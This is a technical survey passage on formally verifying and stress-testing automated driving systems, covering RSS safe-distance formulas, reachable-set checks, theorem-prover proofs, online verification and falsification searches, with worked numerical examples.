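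Rules can also conflict, as when a broken-down lorry blocks a lane and the only way past is across a solid line. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) handles such conflicts by ranking the rules and choosing the path whose violations are least serious. A test criterion needs a similar ranking, or it will fail a vehicle for crossing the line even when that is the only sensible option.

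### Deriving a safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from physics and the legal duty of care instead of a traffic code. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and automated driving. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses five "common sense" rules mathematically: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if possible without causing another.

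The rule about hitting someone from behind leads to a minimum following distance. In the worst case, the front car, travelling at speed v_f, brakes at B, the hardest braking that can reasonably be expected of it. The rear car, travelling at speed v_r, accelerates at its maximum rate a throughout its response time τ, then brakes at b, the minimum braking it is sure to achieve.

- During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·τ + ½·a·τ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·τ.
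- It then needs (v_r + a·τ)²/(2b) to stop.
- The front car needs v_f²/(2B) to stop.

The gap must be at least the rear car's total distance minus the front car's, or zero if the result is negative:

d_min = v_r·τ + ½·a·τ² + (v_r + a·τ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Let both cars travel at 15 m/s, with τ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

d_min = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32.0 − 14.1 = 25.7 m

If the rear car is certain to brake at 6 m/s² or more, its stopping distance after the response time falls from 32.0 to 21.3 m, and d_min falls to 15.0 m. A car following at 20 m therefore has a margin of −5.7 m under the earlier braking assumption and +5.0 m under this one. The two-second rule would require 30 m in both cases. On ice, with b = 1 m/s² and a front car that still has grip, the formula gives about 122 m, far more than the two-second gap.

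Another driver can cut in and shorten the gap, so RSS prescribes how the rear car must respond instead of requiring the gap to exceed d_min at every moment. Once the gap is too small, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a for the time τ, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars that follow this rule do not collide.

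Koopman and colleagues found cases that the formula misses because it compares only where the two cars stop. If the braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car keeps accelerating for half a second while the front car is already slowing, so the cars need a starting gap of 1.9 m to avoid a collision. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula for such cases.

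They also show how much the safe distance depends on the braking values. For two cars at 25 m/s, the distances in their table range from 1.4 m, when the rear car has much better brakes and grip, to 727 m, when the rear car is on ice and the front car is not. No one would accept a vehicle that always kept the larger gap. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small parts, such as "flat, dry road" and "icy hill", and calculating a separate distance for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has correctly recognised which part it is in, and the vehicle could easily miss a patch of ice under one car's tyres.

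### Priority and hidden traffic

Where two routes cross, RSS requires a car without priority to be able to stop before it enters the other route, even if it first accelerates for the response time. With the values above (and b = 4 m/s²), a car at 10 m/s needs 20.4 m to stop. At that speed, an ego vehicle that has to give way and is 30 m from the conflict zone therefore reaches this limit in just under a second. It may still continue past that point if the cars' possible arrival times do not overlap, or if it is far enough ahead that the other car could stay behind it even if the ego vehicle braked hard.

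Under RSS, a car with priority may drive normally, but "right of way is given, not taken". If another car is stuck in the junction and there is room to stop, the car with the green light has to stop. If someone enters when it is too late for the car with priority to stop, RSS does not hold it responsible.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the ego vehicle assume that hidden road users keep within a reasonable speed, which depends on the road and on who has priority. The vehicle must approach slowly enough to cope with anyone travelling up to that speed. They also considered having it assume that a car might come from behind a hedge at any speed, but it could then never cross.

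A similar assumption applies to a car hidden by the one in front. At 30 m/s, a vehicle that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, so it would have to keep at least that gap if it had to allow for a stationary car hidden ahead. RSS instead lets it assume that the driver in front is also keeping a safe distance. If that driver swerves at the last moment and reveals a stopped car, the follower may hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no one may be clearly responsible for such a crash.

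### Blame, prevention and who sets the numbers

Critics have most strongly challenged RSS's focus on blame. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) describes RSS as guaranteeing that a car which follows the policy will not be held responsible for an accident, rather than that no accident will happen. It adds that delays can cause the two cars to calculate different times for when the blame began. The companies' own publicity encouraged this reading, with Intel, Mobileye's parent company, calling for standards that "definitively assign accident fault".

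Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, replied that human judgment includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". RSS requires a car to avoid a collision that someone else is causing, even by crossing a solid line, as long as this does not cause another collision. Shashua also challenged critics to find a crash in which RSS assigns blame in a way that contradicts common sense, and reported that Mobileye had found no such case among 37 crash types that cover 99.4% of the crashes in a US government study.

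The duty to take evasive action is a good answer to the criticism that RSS is only about liability. The 37 crash types are weaker evidence because they concern whether RSS assigns blame to the right driver, not how many crashes remain. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s². It stops 2.8 m sooner, and a follower that started at exactly 25.7 m and did no more than RSS requires would hit it at about 4.7 m/s. Under RSS, the driver in front would be at fault. A real follower would probably brake harder than 4 m/s² and avoid the crash, but the formula doesn't show how often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove within their model that there would be no collisions if everyone complied, but an ADS shares the road with people who do not.

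The same example shows why the parameter values are open to dispute. Raising B protects against harder braking but lengthens every gap. If B were unlimited, the ego vehicle would have to stay 39.8 m back in case the car in front stopped instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between safety and usefulness, and argue that regulators should set the values.

The nearest thing to an agreed basis is IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE. Jack Weast of Intel, one of Koopman's co-authors, chaired the group that wrote it for over two years before IEEE (2022) named Francesca Favaro of Waymo as acting chair. For a set of scenarios, the standard lists the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour by other road users that a safety model has to take into account, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It does not adopt RSS as the test of safe driving.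 The working group excludes perception errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee safety in all scenarios. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding values for the assumptions. Two developers can therefore both account for the front car's braking but choose different values for it, and so disagree about whether the same run was safe.

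## What a proof of safety establishes

A simulation run tests one behaviour of the other driver, while a proof covers every behaviour that a mathematical model allows. Suppose the other car at the crossing is 30 m from the conflict zone and travelling at 10 m/s, and its driver can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s². After t seconds the car has travelled at most 10t + 1.5t² metres, however the driver uses the pedals, so it needs at least 2.24 seconds to reach the conflict zone. If the ego vehicle has left the zone by then, the two cars cannot collide in it.

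### Computing everywhere a car could be

Reachability analysis extends this calculation to roads with bends, several lanes and several road users. A road user's reachable set contains every state it could occupy at a given time under stated limits on its behaviour. *SPOT* (Koschi and Althoff, 2017) describes an open-source program from the Technical University of Munich that computes where surrounding vehicles could be. The program reads traffic scenes in the format of CommonRoad, a public collection of motion-planning problems that Althoff's group created.

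For each vehicle, the program works roughly as follows:

1. It takes the measured position and speed and widens them into ranges that allow for measurement error.
2. It applies the acceleration limit alone. A car that can accelerate at no more than a in any direction must, after t seconds, be within ½at² of the point it would have reached at constant velocity.
3. It computes another set from the road and the traffic rules. The car follows its lanes, does not reverse, and stops accelerating at a chosen speed, such as the speed limit plus a margin.
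4. It keeps only the positions that lie in both sets, and removes those where the other driver would illegally cut in too close to the ego vehicle.
5. It repeats this for successive time intervals. A plan passes if the ego vehicle never touches the set for the same interval.

If only the acceleration limit of 8 m/s² applied, the other car at the crossing could be between 4 and 36 m further on after two seconds. The weaker engine and the ban on reversing narrow the range to between 6.25 and 26 m.

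| Time | Closest the car could be to the conflict zone | Furthest it could be | Length of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 24.6 m | 26.0 m | 1.4 m |
| 1 s | 18.5 m | 24.0 m | 5.5 m |
| 2 s | 4.0 m | 23.8 m | 19.8 m |
| 3 s | 13.5 m past its near edge | 23.8 m | 37.3 m |

The furthest distance remains constant because a driver who brakes hard stops after 6.25 m and may never reach the conflict zone. The other car could therefore be in the zone at any time from 2.24 seconds onwards, so any plan that puts the ego vehicle there after that fails the check.

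Koschi and Althoff point out that nobody can compute the exact set for realistic vehicle dynamics, so the program computes a larger one that is certain to contain it. The program therefore rejects some safe plans, but any plan that passes is free of collisions as long as the assumptions hold. The computation typically takes less than 1% of the period it predicts, fast enough to use while driving.

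A weaker use of reachable sets is to help a planner choose what to do. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) ran such a decision program on 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios. One of the planners it guided had no instruction to avoid collisions but still produced collision-free paths most of the time. This suggests that the guidance helps, but proving safety would require checking the final path.

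### Proof by an invariant

A theorem prover can establish a result once for all speeds and distances because it works with symbols instead of numbers, whereas a reachability program repeats its calculation for each new situation. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a logic, developed by André Platzer, for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous movement. In this logic, [α]P means that every state the system α can reach satisfies P. The program KeYmaera X helps people construct proofs in this logic and automates much of the work.

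A vehicle's controller repeats its loop indefinitely, so no one can check each round separately. A safety proof therefore needs an invariant, a property that is true at the start and stays true after every round. *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (2017) gives a small example. A number x starts above zero. In each round, the system either subtracts 1, which it may do only if x is above 1, or lets x grow for a while. The invariant "x is above zero" can be used to prove that x never becomes negative. Subtracting 1 from a number above 1 leaves a number above zero, and growth cannot make x smaller, so x stays above zero for any number of rounds.

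Loos and Platzer, in *Safe Intersections* (2011), used this method for two cars whose lanes cross at a traffic light. Keeping one of the two lights red at all times is not enough, because a light that turned red just in front of a fast car would leave it no room to stop. Their invariant for each car is that whenever its light is red, the car has either passed the light or is further from it than its stopping distance, v²/(2B), where v is its speed and B its braking rate. To preserve the invariant, the light may turn from yellow to red only if the car has passed or its distance is greater than

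v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(½Aε² + vε)

Here A is the car's maximum acceleration and ε is the longest time between updates. At 10 m/s, with B = 8 m/s², A = 3 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s, this comes to 6.25 + 7.39 = 13.6 m. A driver 15 m away could accelerate for the full half second before noticing the yellow light and still be able to stop.

The proof for a single car and light took 4,142 steps, nine of them supplied by people. For two cars, Loos and Platzer split the requirement into three parts. The proofs that neither car runs its red light took 178,539 and 170,210 steps, of which people supplied 443 and 378. The proof that one light is always red took 91,112 steps, all automatic. Adding one car and one light made the proof about a hundred times as long, even though the model treats cars as points and lanes as lines, and assumes that sensors are accurate and brakes act instantly.

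The traffic light in their model also has access to the cars' positions, and an unsignalled crossing has no such light to coordinate them. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) builds on RSS instead and presents what it calls the first framework for automated proofs about intersections.

Adding cars also creates dangers that do not arise with only two. Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), give the example of a car that changes lanes after asking the car ahead of the gap to speed up and the car behind it to slow down. If two cars do this at once, the car between them may be asked to do both. Their controller lets a car change lanes only if there is already enough space. They proved that it prevents collisions for any number of cars and lanes on a straight highway. The proof starts with two cars in one lane, and its condition on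 the gap compares stopping distances much as the RSS formula does.

### Checking each manoeuvre before the car makes it

A proof about one controller no longer applies once developers replace it, and they change their planners often. Online verification avoids this problem by checking each planned movement while the vehicle drives. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim to guarantee what they call legal safety, which means that the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

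Pek and Althoff explain the procedure in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (2021). The planner proposes a path, usually assuming that other road users will do the most likely thing. A separate safety layer computes the reachable sets of those road users and looks for the last point on the path from which the vehicle could still brake or swerve clear of them. This escape must end in a state where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place. The vehicle may follow the path up to that point, and the layer stores the escape. If the layer finds no new escape in the next cycle, the vehicle carries out the stored one, which already allows for everything the other road users could legally have done since.

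Suppose the ego vehicle is also 30 m from the conflict zone and moving at 10 m/s. It must travel 36 m to clear the zone, which takes 3.6 seconds at constant speed or 2.6 seconds if it accelerates at 3 m/s². Both times are longer than 2.24 seconds, so the layer cannot approve the crossing, but it can let the vehicle continue towards the zone. The vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², the limit for Pek and Althoff's test car. Ignoring any delay, it can therefore continue for 17.5 m, or 1.75 seconds, before checking again whether it can cross.

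- If the other driver has held 10 m/s, that car is now 12.5 m from the zone and could enter it in 1.08 seconds. The ego vehicle would need 1.85 seconds to clear the zone, so it stops.
- If the other driver has been braking at 2.5 m/s², that car is 16.3 m away at 5.6 m/s and cannot enter for at least 1.92 seconds. The ego vehicle may go first.

With newer measurements, the layer can approve a manoeuvre that it rejected 1.75 seconds earlier. Waiting does not reduce safety, because the ego vehicle could have stopped at any time in between.

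Pek and Althoff tried the method in 127 experiments with a BMW on a closed site. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose speeds at random and steered from side to side towards a foam car, and the safety layer stopped the BMW just in front of it. The moving cars and pedestrians existed only in the BMW's software. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) also uses a left turn from recorded Munich traffic to test a planner that ignored all other road users. The safety layer held the vehicle back until a cyclist had passed, then let it turn ahead of an oncoming car. It braked at up to 6 m/s² and kept the vehicle standing for less than two seconds. These tests are good evidence that a small program can keep a bad planner from causing a collision, but weaker evidence about traffic, because the left turn was a log replay, in which the recorded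 road users could not react to the vehicle.

### Why a provably safe car may wait for ever

Now suppose that both cars have stopped 5 m from the conflict zone. If the other driver sets off at 3 m/s², that car reaches the zone in 1.83 seconds. The ego vehicle, with the same acceleration, has 11 m to travel and needs 2.71 seconds. Even if it first creeps up to the edge of the zone, it still needs 2.0 seconds to get across. The layer therefore refuses. The other driver may wave, flash the headlights or sit there for ten minutes, and the answer stays the same, because the reachable set still includes setting off at full acceleration. If the other car has the same safety layer, it waits for the same reason. (Had it stopped 7 m back, the ego vehicle could have crept forward and gone.)

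Neither car has violated a safety requirement. Progress is a separate property that needs its own proof. Platzer, in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements*, distinguishes [α]P, which states that all runs satisfy P, from ⟨α⟩P, which states that at least one run ends with P true. "The ego vehicle gets across" is true in the second sense even in this stand-off, since the other driver might stay put. A passenger wants a vehicle that gets across whatever the other driver does. Under the limits assumed here, no controller can guarantee both this and safety. Loos and Platzer left progress to future research. Their model always permits braking, and its cars start to brake for a red light even when it is miles away.

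Researchers in the field accept that worst-case prediction has a real drawback. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) describes it as safe but often too conservative to leave the planner a feasible path. The usual remedy is to assume more about how other road users will behave. At a German crossing without signs, a vehicle coming from the right has priority. If that is the ego vehicle, the prediction can leave out the possibility that the other driver enters first. This ends the stand-off at once, but the guarantee no longer covers a driver who ignores the rule.

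Pek and Althoff measured how often their safety layer would have interfered with ordinary driving. A person drove a 17 km route near Munich four times, and the researchers later checked the recorded driving. On the drive with the most interventions, the layer could not verify safety in 101 of its 6,157 checks. The researchers judged 47 of these alarms to be justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front, and 54 to be false. Of the false alarms, 33 occurred because the prediction did not yet include right-of-way rules. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds.

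An alarm in 1.6% of checks is reassuring for a car following a road. It has little bearing on the stand-off, because the driver had priority on most of the route and a person free to take small risks had already decided when to go.

### From the model to the road

A proof establishes that a model meets a requirement. To conclude that a real vehicle is safe, a developer also has to show that:

- the requirement describes safe driving;
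- the vehicle moves as the model predicts;
- other road users stay within the assumed limits;
- perception errors stay within stated bounds;
- the software does what the controller in the model does.

The survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that formal verification depends on a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do. Such a statement can still be the wrong one, as Pek's work on legal safety shows. Pek describes a recorded scene in which a man looking at his phone steps into the road. Pek's formalised rules forbid pedestrians to cross in front of passing vehicles, so the standard prediction would have assumed that he stayed on the pavement. Pek removed that rule for him in advance, and the vehicle slowed down in time. On the road, another program would have to predict which pedestrians are about to break the rules, and the vehicle's safety would depend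 on that prediction. One advantage of the method is that an authority can read the assumption about pedestrians and demand a stricter one, for example near schools, which it cannot do with a planner whose assumptions are spread over millions of trained weights.

Real brakes act after a delay, so a vehicle model that assumes instant braking underestimates the stopping distance. At 10 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 2 m. Engineers can account for such effects by enlarging the set of positions the ego vehicle might occupy. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff, 2019) does this for steering and speed errors, sensor noise and inaccuracies in the model.

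Conformance testing checks whether the enlarged set is large enough. Engineers drive the real vehicle through many manoeuvres and check that every measured movement lies inside the set the model predicts. If the model assumes braking of at least 8 m/s², the car should stop from 10 m/s within 6.25 m. If the car needs 6.8 m on a wet track, the model does not conform, and the engineers have to assume about 7.3 m/s² and repeat the proof. No finite number of manoeuvres covers every tyre and road surface, so the proof still depends on incomplete testing. But these tests concern the mechanics of one vehicle, which vary far less than the behaviour of everyone it might meet.

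Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on other road users to comply, but their own guarantee also depends on others obeying the law. The best way to address this is to monitor the assumptions during the drive. SPOT drops an assumption for an individual driver as soon as it detects a violation. For example, it allows for higher speeds once a driver has exceeded the speed limit by more than a set margin.

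Such a monitor can act only after the violation has begun. Suppose the ego vehicle is 16 m from the conflict zone at 10 m/s and will clear it in 2.2 seconds, just before the other car's earliest predicted arrival at 2.24 seconds. But the other driver accelerates at 4 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 3 m/s², and so will arrive at 2.11 seconds. After the first half second, that car is travelling at 12 m/s rather than the predicted maximum of 11.5 m/s. If the sensors can measure that difference, the ego vehicle still has time to speed up and clear the zone at 1.9 seconds. It would not have time to respond to a driver who swerves across the centre line a few metres away.

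**Perception.** A reachable set can account for an error of known size. If the other car's distance is uncertain by 2 m and its speed by 0.5 m/s, its earliest arrival moves from 2.24 to 2.06 seconds, so the ego vehicle has to be a little more careful. But a car that the perception software misses has no reachable set. Pek and Althoff assume that the vehicle detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view, which is the least secure assumption in their method. Their layer responds to uncertainty that the perception software reports, which caused 18 of the 47 justified alarms on the Munich drive, but it cannot respond to errors that the software does not report.

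**The software.** Even a correct method can be implemented incorrectly. Of the 54 false alarms, 14 occurred when the program that searches for escape manoeuvres failed to find one, probably because of numerical errors and data conversion between two programming languages. These errors made the system too cautious, but a bug could also make it approve an unsafe plan. Pek, Koschi and Althoff reply that prototypes of their safety layer have only a few thousand lines of code, few enough for a developer to verify with existing tools, and that the much larger planner needs no proof.

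Another safeguard is to compare the running system with the model that was proved safe. ModelPlex, a method Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016, derives a monitor from the model. The monitor checks whether the model allows the controller's latest decision and the vehicle's latest movement. If either is not allowed, the proof no longer applies and the vehicle has to switch to a fallback. This protects against mistakes in both the code and the vehicle model, provided that the measurements are good and the fallback still works.

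### Neural-network planners and perception

To prove something about a neural network, a program has to bound its output for a whole range of inputs. The simplest way is to pass the range through the network one layer at a time, but this ignores how the numbers are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always zero, yet a calculation that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Better methods keep some of these relations, but the overestimate still grows with the size of the network, until the computed set of outputs is too large to prove anything useful.

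According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), this kind of reachability analysis is practical only for small controllers with hundreds of neurons. Generative motion planners, which produce candidate paths, have millions, and the paper calls verifying them directly intractable. It leaves the planner unverified and instead proves that a small tracking controller keeps the vehicle safe as it follows the planner's paths, for a continuous range of starting states. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachability analysis to make a large language model's driving decisions safe. In both, as in the safety layer of Pek and colleagues, a large network proposes what the vehicle should do, and the safety proof relies on a much smaller component. Researchers also continue to work on proofs that include the networks themselves. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for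 Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) covers networks that model the vehicle's movement as well as those that control it.

Perception is harder because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a car 30 m away. Researchers can instead use a method called conformal prediction to estimate a bound on the error from data. Suppose engineers measure the error in the estimated distance to the other car in 99 recorded scenes, and the 95th smallest error is 1.8 m. In a new scene of the same kind, the error will be at most 1.8 m with a probability of at least 95%. A reachability program can use this figure as its bound on measurement error. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines the two kinds of method and lets the bound vary with the state of the system, which makes sense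 because a distant car is harder to locate than a near one. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) address controllers that must act on such uncertain estimates.

These bounds work for networks of any size, but they are much weaker than a proof. They require new scenes to be statistically similar to the recorded ones, and *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* warns that vehicles under feedback control often break this condition. An ADS that brakes earlier than the human drivers in the recordings will see the crossing from different positions and at different moments. A 95% probability also allows one scene in twenty to exceed the bound. To reduce that to one in a million by the same method, engineers would need at least 999,999 recorded scenes with known true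 distances.

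## Searching for scenarios in which the vehicle fails

Falsification is an automated search for a scenario in which the ego vehicle violates a stated requirement, such as avoiding every collision. Developers can use it when they cannot prove that an ADS meets the requirement. Unlike a proof, falsification needs no model of how the ADS works inside, but it cannot show that the vehicle always meets the requirement.

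A falsification program uses the results so far to choose the next run. Random testing also looks for failures, but it draws each scenario without regard to earlier results, so it may need millions of runs to hit a rare failure.

### The search loop

Suppose a perception fault keeps the ADS from ever detecting the other car, so the ego vehicle holds 10 m/s from 30 m away. The other car starts 32 m from the conflict zone at 10 m/s, and its driver brakes for two seconds at some rate between 0 and 4 m/s². The requirement is a post-encroachment time (PET) of at least 1.0 second, so the robustness value is the PET minus 1.0. The program then repeats four steps:

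1. It chooses a braking rate.
2. The simulator runs the encounter.
3. A monitor computes the robustness value.
4. The program uses all the values so far to choose the next rate, and stops when a value is negative or the computing budget runs out.

| Run | Other driver's braking | PET | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 m/s² | 4.7 s | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 m/s² | 1.8 s | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 m/s² | 0.5 s | −0.5 |

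The robustness value fell when the driver braked less, so the program tried even weaker braking and found a violation. Random guessing would have done about as well here, because roughly half the values in the range lead to a violation. Guidance helps when there are many parameters and few failures, provided that the robustness value falls as the search gets closer to a failure.

*VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit that automates this loop for systems with machine-learning components. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021), Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues tried it on seven situations from NHTSA's pre-crash catalogue in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The centres of the ego vehicle and any other vehicle had to stay at least 5 m apart. This requirement is crude, because two cars driving safely side by side in 3.5 m lanes violate it. Each search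 lasted 30 minutes, and running five simulations at once produced about three to five times as many runs.

The researchers compared several ways of choosing the next parameters. Halton sampling spreads the runs evenly and ignores their results. Cross-entropy sampling concentrates on the values that have already produced failures. Multi-armed bandit sampling divides each parameter's range into buckets and picks the bucket with the highest score:

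score = share of failures in the bucket + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of runs so far and n is the number in that bucket. After 100 runs, a bucket with 10 failures in 50 runs scores 0.20 + 0.43 = 0.63. A bucket with no failures in five runs scores 1.36, so the program tries the less-tested bucket next. Bandit sampling found slightly fewer failures than cross-entropy sampling, but more varied ones.

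In another test, several cars drove into a four-way intersection with the ego vehicle, and the 5 m requirement applied separately to five of them. Cross-entropy sampling found no failures when a run had to violate all five requirements to count as one, since an all-or-nothing criterion gives a search no direction. A bandit sampler that gave credit for each violation, in an order of priority, did find a run that violated all five.

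### Bayesian optimisation

A detailed simulation can take a minute or more, so it may be worth using some computing time to choose each scenario well. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the robustness values from the runs so far. The model predicts the robustness of any untested scenario and gives an uncertainty for that prediction. The program next runs a scenario for which the prediction is low or the uncertainty large, then refits the model. Corso and colleagues call the method a natural choice when runs take a lot of computation or their results are partly random, but note that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many parameters and many runs.

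This is a serious limit in traffic, where describing one driver who can choose a new acceleration every half second for ten seconds already takes 20 parameters. In *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation*, Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) instead search over the position the other driver is trying to reach. ProSim, a traffic model trained on recorded driving, generates the driver's movements towards that position and adapts them to the ego vehicle at each step.

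The planner under test repeatedly computes the fastest collision-free way to its goal, assuming that every other car will follow its lane at constant speed. Its task was to move into the right-hand lane of a highway with one other car nearby. The search tried to minimise the smallest distance between the two cars during a run. For each of three starting positions, the researchers compared 75 runs chosen by Bayesian optimisation with 75 runs whose goals were evenly spread.

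| Other car starts | Collisions, Bayesian optimisation | Collisions, evenly spread goals | Mean closest distance, Bayesian optimisation | Mean closest distance, evenly spread goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front | 16% | 0% | 1.91 m | 2.72 m |
| Front right | 35% | 12% | 1.84 m | 3.01 m |
| Behind | 21% | 3% | 1.98 m | 4.22 m |

When the other car started ahead and braked, the planner tended to run into it from behind. When the other car started behind, it overtook and merged into the lane that the planner was entering. The other car's paths were about as varied as with evenly spread goals, so the search had not just repeated one crash.

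These results show that the search is efficient, but this planner's failures were easy to find. Both weaknesses follow from its assumption about other cars, and an engineer who knew of that assumption could have predicted them. The percentages are not crash rates, because the search was designed to look for collisions.

Mondelli and colleagues acknowledge that goals cannot represent a drunk, distracted or panicking driver, and that models trained on traffic data are poor at producing the unusual behaviour that contributes to real accidents. Goals may also be too coarse for the crossing, where a driver who insists on going first and one who gives way can have the same destination.

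### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios and breeds new ones from the most dangerous. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, applied it to a pedestrian who crosses in front of the ego vehicle. The parameters were the vehicle's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. The search started with 20 scenarios spread over the ranges of these parameters. To create new scenarios, it selected pairs of parents, favouring those that came closest to a violation, combined their values and changed some of them slightly. It then ran the new scenarios, kept the most critical ones for the next generation, and repeated the process for three hours.

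Corso and colleagues note that such methods rely largely on rules of thumb and are not guaranteed to converge, but can work well with very large input spaces. The choice of score matters here too. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) first evolves scenarios with as many conflicts as possible and only then searches for collisions, so the search can make progress before any crash occurs. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also lets the number of automated vehicles change from one generation to the next.

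### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing chooses the actions of other road users step by step, as a sequence of decisions. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used it on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at about 40 km/h. At every step the program chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor readings. It learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward:

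- 0 on reaching a collision;
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance between car and pedestrian, if the run ends without one;
- −log(1 + M) at every other step.

M measures how unusual the chosen action is. For a single quantity, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. The large penalty makes almost any collision better than no collision, and the small penalties favour collisions that result from ordinary behaviour.

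The reward only approximates likelihood. It penalizes one action three standard deviations from the average by log 4 = 1.4, and three actions of one standard deviation each by a total of 3 × log 2 = 2.1. The reward therefore favors the single extreme action, even though the three mild ones are about 20 times as likely under the normal distribution that the paper assumes. The paper also assumes that the pedestrian holds course on average, whatever the car does.

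Koren and colleagues compared two ways of searching for collisions. In the first of three situations, deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the actions, needed 800,000 simulator steps, while a tree search needed 491 million. In the second, the tree search needed only 1.85 million. The second situation also exposed a real fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. In the other two, the pedestrian turned towards the car, and the researchers concede that such collisions don't show a designer what to improve.

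### Collisions that nobody could have avoided

A program rewarded for any collision will readily produce useless ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran the standard method with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures, a pedestrian came too close to a car, typically one that had already stopped. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found that most studies did not consider whether the failure was avoidable.

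Avoidability is hard to define because it depends on the moment from which the analyst assesses the crash and on which actions by other drivers the ego vehicle should have allowed for. Suppose another driver has stopped 1 m short of the conflict zone and sets off at 3 m/s² when the ego vehicle is 5 m from the zone and travelling at 10 m/s. The other car enters the zone after 0.8 seconds. The ego vehicle cannot stop before the zone, because even braking at 8 m/s² takes 6.25 m, and it cannot get clear in time, because that takes 0.96 seconds if it accelerates at 3 m/s². Once the other car sets off, no driver could prevent the crash by braking or accelerating, but any driver could have prevented it two seconds earlier by slowing down in case the other car pulled out.

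*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the two seconds before impact, the ego vehicle had at least 5 m of free space to one side or more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres of clear road ahead, where v is its speed. In the example, the ego vehicle was about 17 m from the conflict zone two seconds before impact and needed 9.2 m to stop. The crash therefore counts as avoidable, although the other driver set off less than a second before impact.

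Ghazal and colleagues' search uses one language model to write scenarios and a stronger one to redirect it when progress stalls. About 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision, but only 60% of the collisions involving CARLA's built-in autopilot passed the check (40% in one set-up and 80% in the other). They consider a pass weak evidence of a correctable fault.

*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead keeps a collision only if the camera and the lidar both detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames before impact. This removes collisions with someone who steps out from behind a hedge. If "detected" refers to the output of the perception software, it also removes collisions in which the software failed to detect a visible car, which are among the most useful to find.

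*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a limit on likelihood with an avoidability check. A neural network trained on recorded traffic estimates the probability of each of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate for the other car's next movement. The program keeps the 20 most likely and picks the one that brings the car closest to the ego vehicle, unless a second network predicts that the ego vehicle could then no longer avoid a collision.

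The researchers tested the method on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's public data. They first let the ego vehicle repeat its recorded path and counted collisions, then put a planner in control and counted the scenarios it solved.

| Method | Collisions when the ego vehicle repeats its recording | Scenarios that the planner solves |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT, an earlier method | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| SaFeR without the avoidability check | 82.7% | 52.7% |
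| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

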